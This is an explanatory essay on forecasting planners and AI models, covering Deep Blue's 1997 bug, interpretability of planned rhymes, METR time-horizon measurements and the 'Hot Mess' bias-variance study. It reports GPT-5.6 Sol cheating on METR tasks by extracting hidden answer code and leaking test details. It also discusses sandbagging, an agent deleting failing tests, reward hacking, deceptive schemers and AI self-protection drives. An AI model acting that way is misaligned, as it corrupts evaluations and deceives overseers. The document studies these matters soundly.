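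Deep Blue's programmers knew how it worked, but they couldn't foresee its moves because that knowledge didn't give them the results of its calculations. An observer can, however, use calculations that the planner has already done. During a search, a chess program stores the line of play it currently rates best. Someone who reads its memory can learn the next move just before the program plays it, and perhaps several moves after that. But the forecast may fail as soon as the opponent makes an unexpected reply and the program has to search again.

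Running a copy of the planner reproduces its steps only if the copy receives the same inputs. In a chess game, these include the opponent's moves, which the observer doesn't know in advance. With language models, even the small rounding differences described in the previous section can eventually make the copy take different steps from the original.

### Reading a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of a stored plan inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could also produce such a rhyme without a plan, by choosing the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

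To find out, the researchers built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million "features", components that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a rhyme. They then traced which features influenced which others. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

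The replacement model is imperfect, so this was only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing those features in the original and activating a feature for "green" instead. This changed the probabilities of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

If an observer thinks eight rhymes are equally likely, the entropy of the forecast is 3 bits. If the observer then sees that only "rabbit" and "habit" are active, and treats them as equally likely, the entropy falls to 1 bit. The observer now has a good idea of how the line will end but still doesn't know the words that lead up to it.

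The researchers chose this example from their successes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The example is also weak evidence about superior planning, since most people can think of a rhyme for "grab it".

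In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for planned rhymes in three other families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They used probing, which trains a simple formula to read information from a model's internal state, and activation patching, which replaces part of that state to see whether the output changes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information when it wrote the rhyme.

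Information that a model doesn't use may still help an observer predict its output, just as a barometer helps people predict a storm that it doesn't cause. But that information is less useful for predicting the effect of a change. Forcing the barometer's needle up won't keep the rain away, and altering a rhyme that the model doesn't rely on may not change the poem.

Knowing the real mechanism helps predict the effects of such changes, as the Dallas example shows. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An observer who knew only that the model usually gets capitals right would have had no reason to expect that answer. Inspection adds little to the forecast of "Austin" under ordinary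 conditions, but it can show what the model will do when those conditions change.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and reading it is much easier than tracing features. The text can show the model's next steps and its goal if it reflects the calculation that determines what the model does. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

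Less readable reasoning weakens some forecasts more than others. Suppose a company asks a programming agent to make a failing program pass its tests. An overseer who knows the agent's record may be confident that the tests will pass, whether or not its reasoning is readable. But the agent could make them pass by fixing the program or by deleting the tests that fail. If its reasoning mentions deleting tests, the overseer can predict that it will. Without that evidence, the overseer has to inspect the finished work, and may not know what to look for if the agent is the better programmer.

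## Not knowing what a system can do

An amateur who plays a stranger in a park has capability uncertainty, because he doesn't know whether the stranger is better, worse or about the same. He can't predict the stranger's moves or the result. An amateur who plays Kasparov can't predict the moves either, but he can predict the result because he knows Kasparov is the better player.

The Elo rating system puts numbers on the difference. If the opponent's rating is d points above the amateur's, then

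opponent's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If the amateur knows that the opponent is 400 points stronger, the opponent's expected score is 0.91, or about ten points in every eleven games.

Suppose the amateur thinks the stranger is equally likely to be 400 points weaker, equally strong, or 400 points stronger. The stranger's expected scores in these cases are 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91, which average 0.50. If we ignore draws, the amateur's uncertainty about the result is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, compared with 0.44 bits against the opponent known to be stronger.

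A player known to be exactly equal also has an expected score of 0.50, but the two cases differ over a longer match. Over ten games, an equal player will probably score about 5 points. The stranger will probably score about 1, 5 or 9, and the amateur can't tell which.

The amateur can predict who will win without knowing exactly how strong the opponent is. Suppose the opponent is certainly stronger, but the gap is equally likely to be 50, 400 or 800 rating points. The opponent's expected scores are then 0.57, 0.91 and 0.99, and their average of 0.82 is high enough for Vingean uncertainty.

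### What testing can settle

The amateur can learn about the stranger by playing. If the stranger keeps winning, and we again ignore draws, Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| Games the stranger has won in a row | Chance that the stranger is 400 points stronger | Stranger's expected score in the next game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.89 |

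After losing five games, the amateur can predict the result of another game almost as well as if they had known the stranger's rating from the start. They still can't predict the stranger's moves, because losing hasn't taught them to find the moves a much stronger player finds, so testing has turned their capability uncertainty into Vingean uncertainty.

A test gives little information about a system's ability when the system always passes it or always fails it. Suppose a chess program beats the amateur 20 times in a row. A program rated 800 points above the amateur would do this about 82% of the time, and one rated 2,000 points above would do it almost always, so the games hardly help the amateur tell which of the two programs they are playing. The amateur can still predict the next game, but finding out whether the program could beat a grandmaster requires testing it against stronger opponents.

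### Options nobody thought of

Testers can only test for abilities they have thought of. Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

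A system can be uncontainable because it plans better than the observer, or because it searches among options the observer never considers, even if it is less competent overall. For example, suppose an engineer knows a family of designs of which 20% work, while a machine tries unfamiliar designs at random, of which only 1% work. If the machine can build and test 500 designs, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one working design that the engineer never considered.

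Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported a real case of this in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one, and he used an evolutionary search to find it instead of designing it himself. The search, which had no built-in knowledge of electronics, started with random configurations of a small area of a reprogrammable chip. It tested each configuration on the chip, kept the better ones, and combined and randomly altered them to make the next generation.

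After a few thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that distinguished the tones. The circuit had no clock, the regular signal that normally times digital circuits. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They were probably influencing it through physical effects that engineers usually design circuits to avoid.

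This search was a poor way to design a circuit by most standards. It needed thousands of rounds of trial and error, and its circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip. The search involved chance, but chance alone doesn't explain why the result was surprising. Engineers would not have considered this design because it broke their usual rules. They also couldn't predict success from the search's track record, as an amateur can predict from Kasparov's that he will win, because the search had none.

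Arbital also describes "strong" uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't recognise a successful strategy even after seeing it. For example, people in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they couldn't have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because they didn't know the physics behind it. In chess, by contrast, an amateur who sees the whole of Kasparov's combination can usually follow it.

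An observer can still establish some limits on what a system can do without listing its options. A tablebase shows that no player, however clever, can force a win from a drawn position. Heninger's limit on predicting a pinball's bounces holds for any forecaster. These limits come from a proof or a physical law that covers every possible method. Failing to think of a method is much weaker evidence that none exists, especially when the system searches among options unfamiliar to the observer.

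### A capable driver with an unknown destination

An observer who knows exactly how capable a planner is may still be unable to predict the outcome, because the observer doesn't know its goal. The probability of a result r is

P(r) = Σ P(g) × P(r | g)

where the sum runs over the goals g that the planner might have.

Suppose a visitor gets into a car with a driver who reaches the intended destination 99% of the time. The visitor thinks the driver is equally likely to be going to the airport, the railway station, the hospital or the stadium, so the visitor should assign a probability of about 25% to arriving at the airport. Learning that this driver is going to the airport would raise that probability to 99%, while switching to a driver who succeeds 99.9% of the time, without learning the destination, would barely change it.

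| What the visitor knows about the driver | What the visitor can predict |
|---|---|
| Skilled, and going to the airport | The car will reach the airport |
| Skilled, but the destination is unknown | The car will reach wherever the driver wants to go |
| Going to the airport, but the skill is unknown | The driver will try to reach the airport |
| Neither the skill nor the destination | Very little |

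The visitor may still be able to predict some of the driver's intermediate aims. If the car has too little fuel to reach three of the four destinations, the visitor can put the chance of a fuel stop at about 75%, even though no destination is more than 25% likely. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

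Such forecasts depend on which goals are plausible. A driver who is only going round the corner doesn't need fuel. A chess player who wants to win and one who wants to prolong the game will both avoid being checkmated early, but a grandmaster who is letting a child win may let it happen.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The capabilities of the most advanced AI models are highly uncertain. One widely used measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

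METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to the human time. In simplified notation, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

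where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as Elo's, with the task taking the opponent's place. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would take less time.

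An observer also can't tell from the horizon which tasks a model can do. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the horizon should give each task about a 50% chance of success, but someone who has seen earlier runs can predict the result much more accurately for most of them.

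### From 11 hours to more than 270

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. Recent estimates suggest that horizons double roughly every four months, so the interval covers about 11 months of progress.

METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Too few of the tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail, a problem similar to that of the amateur who has lost 20 games in a row. Of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 take people eight hours or longer.

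The next month, METR (2026) had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

An example with invented figures shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those five attempts. METR's real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied much more:

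| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to over five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

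These figures don't even show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

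The cheating shows how uncertainty about a model's goals can affect a measurement of its capability. METR wanted to know whether the model could do the tasks, but on some of them the model cheated to get a high score. Those attempts don't show whether it could have solved the tasks honestly. The result may also depend on the wording of the instructions, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats.

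### How the analysis moves the figures

Even without cheating, the horizons depend on analysts' choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. METR noted that the results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of the test.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human completion times. METR's analysis treats these as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. The reanalysis found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every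 version of the analysis.

This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. An observer can therefore have good evidence that new models are better than old ones without knowing precisely how good any of them is. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

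Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both grew tenfold.

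Very long horizons are hard even to interpret. In another note from January 2026, METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean. A model with that horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR can't tell which from its tasks, because each is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.

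### Newer tests and real work

In November 2026, METR released an updated suite with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still saw progress on this kind of work, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

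Companies' records of their own work show similar variation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the overall figure is a poor guide to particular kinds of task, because the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

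Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He calculates from the companies' data that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how people measured the tasks. The companies' researchers know their projects well, and may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's testers would. That could explain a factor of ten, but not 33 or 41. The rest probably arises because real work is messier than a task with clear instructions and an automatic check. Hong (2026) also found a gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead its index of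 AI capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a forecast for office work. It doesn't show that the benchmark's results are wrong for the tasks it contains. A model that struggles with vague instructions may still be very capable at a well-defined task such as breaking into a computer.

### When a low score is misleading

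A success shows that a system can do something, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the tester may not have brought out the system's full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. Before its main tests, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that gives the model suitable tools, and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. There can be little time for this work. For its check of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks.

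Too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model solves a task on 5% of independent attempts, it has a 74% chance of failing all six of METR's runs. A user who can make many more attempts and check each one may still get a solution.

A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A grandmaster letting a child win looks weak to anyone who sees only that game. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model needs some such awareness to underperform selectively in tests, but METR's observation doesn't show that this model held anything back. Testers need evidence that a system was trying to succeed before they treat a low score as a limit on what it can do.

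## Telling noise from purpose in observed behaviour

One strange action seldom shows whether a system was pursuing a goal. When an opponent gives up a queen, the cause may be a hidden combination, an oversight, a random draw or a software fault. Behaviour that serves no goal is noise, whether it comes from chance, chaos or a fault. To tell noise from purpose, an observer usually needs more evidence than the action itself, and six tests can supply it:

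| Test | Randomness | Chaos | Better planner | Opacity | Unknown capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Steps vary, with steady frequencies | Steps match if the start is identical | Steps may vary, but the result stays the same | Patterns may appear | The success rate becomes clearer |
| Change the start slightly | No more variation than before | Small gaps grow exponentially | Steps may change, but the result stays the same | Shows which inputs matter | Shows whether success depends on small details |
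| Block the usual route | Runs that would have used it fail | The path changes, and nothing restores the result | The system finds another route | Shows whether the system adapts | Shows whether the system can find another route |
| Measure more precisely | Forecasts don't improve | Forecasts reach slightly further | Steps stay hard to predict | Helps only if it reaches the hidden process | Harder and more varied tasks narrow the range |
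| Add computing power | No help with the next draw | Forecasts reach no further than the measurements allow | Steps become predictable once the observer can match the search | Helps find patterns | Allows more test runs |
| Inspect the internals | Shows the source of chance, but not the next draw | Shows the rule, but not the distant steps | May show the goal or a stored plan | The uncertainty shrinks | May reveal untested abilities |

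The last two columns are less specific because opacity and capability uncertainty describe what the observer knows, not how the system behaves. The planner's column describes a planner with enough time and alternatives to recover.

Blocking the usual route is the most direct test of purpose. Suppose a driverless car has reached the airport on time in 19 of its last 20 trips and crossed the same bridge on 12 of them. If it picks blindly from a fixed list of routes, closing the bridge should cut its on-time arrivals from 95% to about 38%. If it is steering for the airport and another road is open, it should still arrive on time about 95% of the time. If the car arrives on time in 18 of the next 20 trips with the bridge closed, the observer can practically rule out blind choice, which would do that well about twice in a million attempts. A thermostat would also pass this kind of test, so passing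 doesn't show that a system plans better than the observer.

The other tests can mislead when an observer relies on one alone. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), Horgan asked the designers of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whether it always made the same move in a given position. Feng-hsiung Hsu answered that it might not, even with the same program and hardware, because it searched with many processors at once. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* explains that the machine chose the first move it found when two had equal scores, and that its processors didn't always finish in the same order. Hsu's colleague Murray Campbell added that minor changes at the start produced large changes in outcome. Deep Blue was a planner, and an opponent who stopped one of its threats soon faced another. But an observer who only repeated runs might have called it random, and one who only changed the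 starting conditions might have called it chaotic.

### Deep Blue's rook move

In May 1997, Garry Kasparov began a six-game rematch with Deep Blue, which he had beaten the year before. He was winning the first game when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, put a rook on the square d1. According to the game record in *Man vs Machine*, an article on Kasparov's website, he then advanced a pawn to within one square of promotion, and the game ended.

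Campbell explained the move in a radio interview with Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead. The move was so bad that the team resigned immediately.

The statistician Nate Silver interviewed Campbell for his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, which argues that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". In Boyd's retelling in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov spent the evening on the move and wondered whether the machine had thrown a lost game to confuse him or make him overconfident. With the help of his own chess computer, he concluded that Deep Blue had wanted to tempt him into a long, losing sequence of moves. On this reading, the apparent blunder proved that the machine was calculating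 further ahead than he could.

### Where the accounts differ

In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hsu agrees with Campbell that the machine had chosen a move to prolong the game, but a bug made it play a different, losing move. He adds that the chosen move was rook to f5, and that the same bug had earlier made a smaller version, Deep Blue Jr, give up a pawn for no reason in a training game. He links the bug to how the program handled its time limit. The programmer Joseph Hoane fixed it the night after game 1, more than a month after it first caused trouble.

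Later retellings disagree with the designers, and with each other, on several points:

- What the fault was. Finley reports that Campbell told Silver the machine couldn't select a move and simply picked one at random. *Man vs Machine* calls this a "fail-safe", which would make it a deliberate feature. Hsu describes an ordinary mistake in the software.
- When the team fixed it. Nautilus cites Hsu's book but puts the repair after game 4. The passage quoted from the book puts it straight after game 1.
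- Which move it caused. TIME and Finley both connect the bug with a surprisingly refined move in game 2, whereas Campbell and Hsu both place it in game 1.

The designers' accounts deserve more weight because both men worked on the machine. They agree on the game, the type of move and the cause, so the bug is well established. "Random" may be the wrong word for the move, though, because if the fault depended on the clock, someone who knew the code and the exact timing might have predicted it. The move was noise because the program hadn't selected it as a good one, whether or not chance was involved.

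The evidence that the bug unsettled Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team had stayed up analysing the move, but he offered the rest as a theory and said only Kasparov could confirm it. When Foo put the theory to Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, Greengard said he had asked Kasparov, who called it ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. Hyatt also rejects the theory, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats it as speculation.

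### How far one odd move should change a belief

Kasparov's reported reading is a useful example of inference, even if he never made it. An observer who sees an odd move has to weigh two explanations, a competent machine with a hidden reason and a faulty machine with none. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competent machine makes a move this odd 1% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. If π is the probability that the observer gave to a fault beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives

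P(fault | odd move) = 0.5π / (0.5π + 0.01(1 − π))

For the last column below, we assume that the machine makes a second odd move and that the two moves are independent once we know whether the machine is faulty.

| Probability of a fault before the move | After one odd move | After two odd moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99% |
| 2% | 51% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each strange move multiplies the odds of a fault by 50. But if an observer starts by giving a fault zero probability, no number of strange moves can raise that probability, and the observer has to explain each one as increasingly deep strategy.

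Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to start with a high prior, since they had seen the same bug in training. Three months before the match they had also found a fault that made the machine register a queen that wasn't there, according to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Kasparov knew less because, as *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* notes, the team had prepared in secret. But he could have expected some faults in a machine that IBM had recently redesigned. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, a much later interview, he recalled that the computer crashed more than once during the match. A prior of 5% seems more reasonable than 0.1%.

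The 1% figure for a competent machine is also doubtful, because Deep Blue was already losing. When every move loses, even a good program may choose one that looks absurd. If a competent machine makes such moves 10% of the time in lost positions, a 5% prior probability of a fault rises only to 21%. The rook move was therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the same move would have been in an equal position. It was also poor evidence of hidden strength, because the usual inference from a surprising move to hidden value works only if the planner had something to gain.

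Experts can also mistake noise for purpose. Hyatt at first dismissed the bug story because he couldn't imagine anyone programming a chess engine to pick a random move. He suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue saw, which would have required an extremely deep search. Another contributor pointed out that this made it easier to believe Kasparov's team had reasoned the same way. Hyatt changed his mind about the bug after seeing the passages from Hsu's book.

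### The bishop move in game 2

Greengard writes that the real shock came in game 2, when Kasparov set a kind of trap that computers usually fell for. Deep Blue avoided it and made a very strong move. Kasparov later suggested that IBM had cheated. According to Hyatt, Kasparov objected to move 37, when Deep Blue moved a bishop. Kasparov thought any computer would have advanced its queen to win a pawn.

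In this case, inspecting the internals gives a clear answer. Hyatt quotes Deep Blue's log, which records how its move scores changed as it searched deeper. The queen move led at first with a score of 55. One step deeper, its score fell to 32, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Hyatt ran the same position on the chess program Crafty, which made the same switch within half a minute on newer hardware. He concluded that the queen move didn't really win a pawn. The bishop move had a purpose, and ordinary search can explain it without a human helper.

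Kasparov couldn't use this test at the time. He had asked for the detailed logs, but IBM released them only after retiring the machine, The Conversation reports.

Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov could then have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly, but he resigned without seeing this. Greengard describes Kasparov's thinking as "no way the computer would allow that". Campbell likewise suspects that Kasparov missed the draw because he overestimated the machine. This resembles the last row of the table, in which an observer who gives error a probability of zero stops looking for it. Even a small chance of a draw was worth looking for, because resigning scored nothing.

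### Splitting errors into bias and variance

An observer can run a system on the same task many times and measure whether its mistakes repeat. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study how advanced AI models fail. A model may consistently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or it may be a "hot mess", the paper's term for a model whose failures don't further any goal.

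Their method starts from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has bias but no variance. One that reads 2 kg too high or too low each time, but is right on average, has variance but no bias.

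Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead took a model that was already trained and ran it repeatedly on the same question. They define its error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where each sum runs over all the questions in a test. The value is 0 if the model's error is the same on every run, and 1 if all the error comes from variation between runs. Because it is a share, it can rise while the total error falls.

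For multiple-choice questions, their main version of the formula is

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[ D(f̄ ‖ f) ]

Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives in one run, and E is the average over runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The central answer f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term corresponds to bias², and the second is the variance.

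They also used the Brier score, which gave qualitatively similar results and is easier to work out by hand. It represents the right answer to a four-option question as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a choice of the second option as (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the squared distance between the two lists, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Five imaginary models would score as follows:

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
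|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Always wrong, with the wrong option picked at random | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Picks any of the four options at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

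### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task:

| Task | What the model does | Where they looked for variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | The probabilities it gives to the options |
| SWE-bench | Fixes problems in real software projects | Which automatic tests its code passes |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about AI safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected | Its choice of option, or the content of its free-text answers |
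| Synthetic optimisation | Takes small steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | Where it ends up |

The researchers tested three commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The commercial models all date from 2025 and are several generations old, so current models may behave differently. For the synthetic task, the researchers trained their own small models.

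They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the existing models. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. When they checked with 100 runs per question, the averages for a whole test settled at around 30 runs. Estimates for single questions did not necessarily settle, since more runs could still turn up rare answers.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes

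The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues found this by sorting the questions by the model's average reasoning length and dividing them into equal groups. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, and points to this comparison as the main one. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and report a second comparison that keeps the question fixed. For each GPQA question and SWE-bench task, they split the runs at the median amount of reasoning or number of actions. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups scored about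 equally well.

This is better evidence because both groups contain the same questions. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. An early mistake may instead cause the longer reasoning, because the model needs more steps to recover. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their scores and slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made mistakes more scattered, we might have expected a larger budget to increase error-incoherence.

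Answers about AI safety also varied. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set. Free-text answers have no right answer to compare with, so the researchers could measure their variance but not their bias. That variance also generally rose with longer reasoning.

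Averaging several attempts reduces scatter. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the fourth row of the table above, averaging 32 runs would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and error-incoherence from 60% to about 4%, leaving almost entirely systematic error. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

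### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes of every kind. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining mistakes became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster and error-incoherence tended to rise, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

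The synthetic experiment gave a clearer rise. Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended with less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. The models always chose the most likely token, so the variation between runs came from the starting points, not from sampling.

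A third piece of evidence is a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey records opinions, and the raters may have understood coherence in different ways. The instructions described it as optimising one fixed goal, having a consistent set of goals, and not undermining oneself. Commenters on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, pointed out that something can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A thermostat fits the first better than Google does, but that may only be because Google has more complicated goals.

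### Industrial accidents or misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models doing complex tasks are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. They expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, partly because, they say, variation builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. They also argue that a system that generates one step after another won't act as an optimiser unless developers work hard to make it one.

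The researchers still take systematic failures seriously. A more capable model trained on the wrong objective may pursue that objective more accurately. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so they recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

RobertM argues in his critique that the measure can't support such conclusions. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 100%, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. A broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which hide their real aims.

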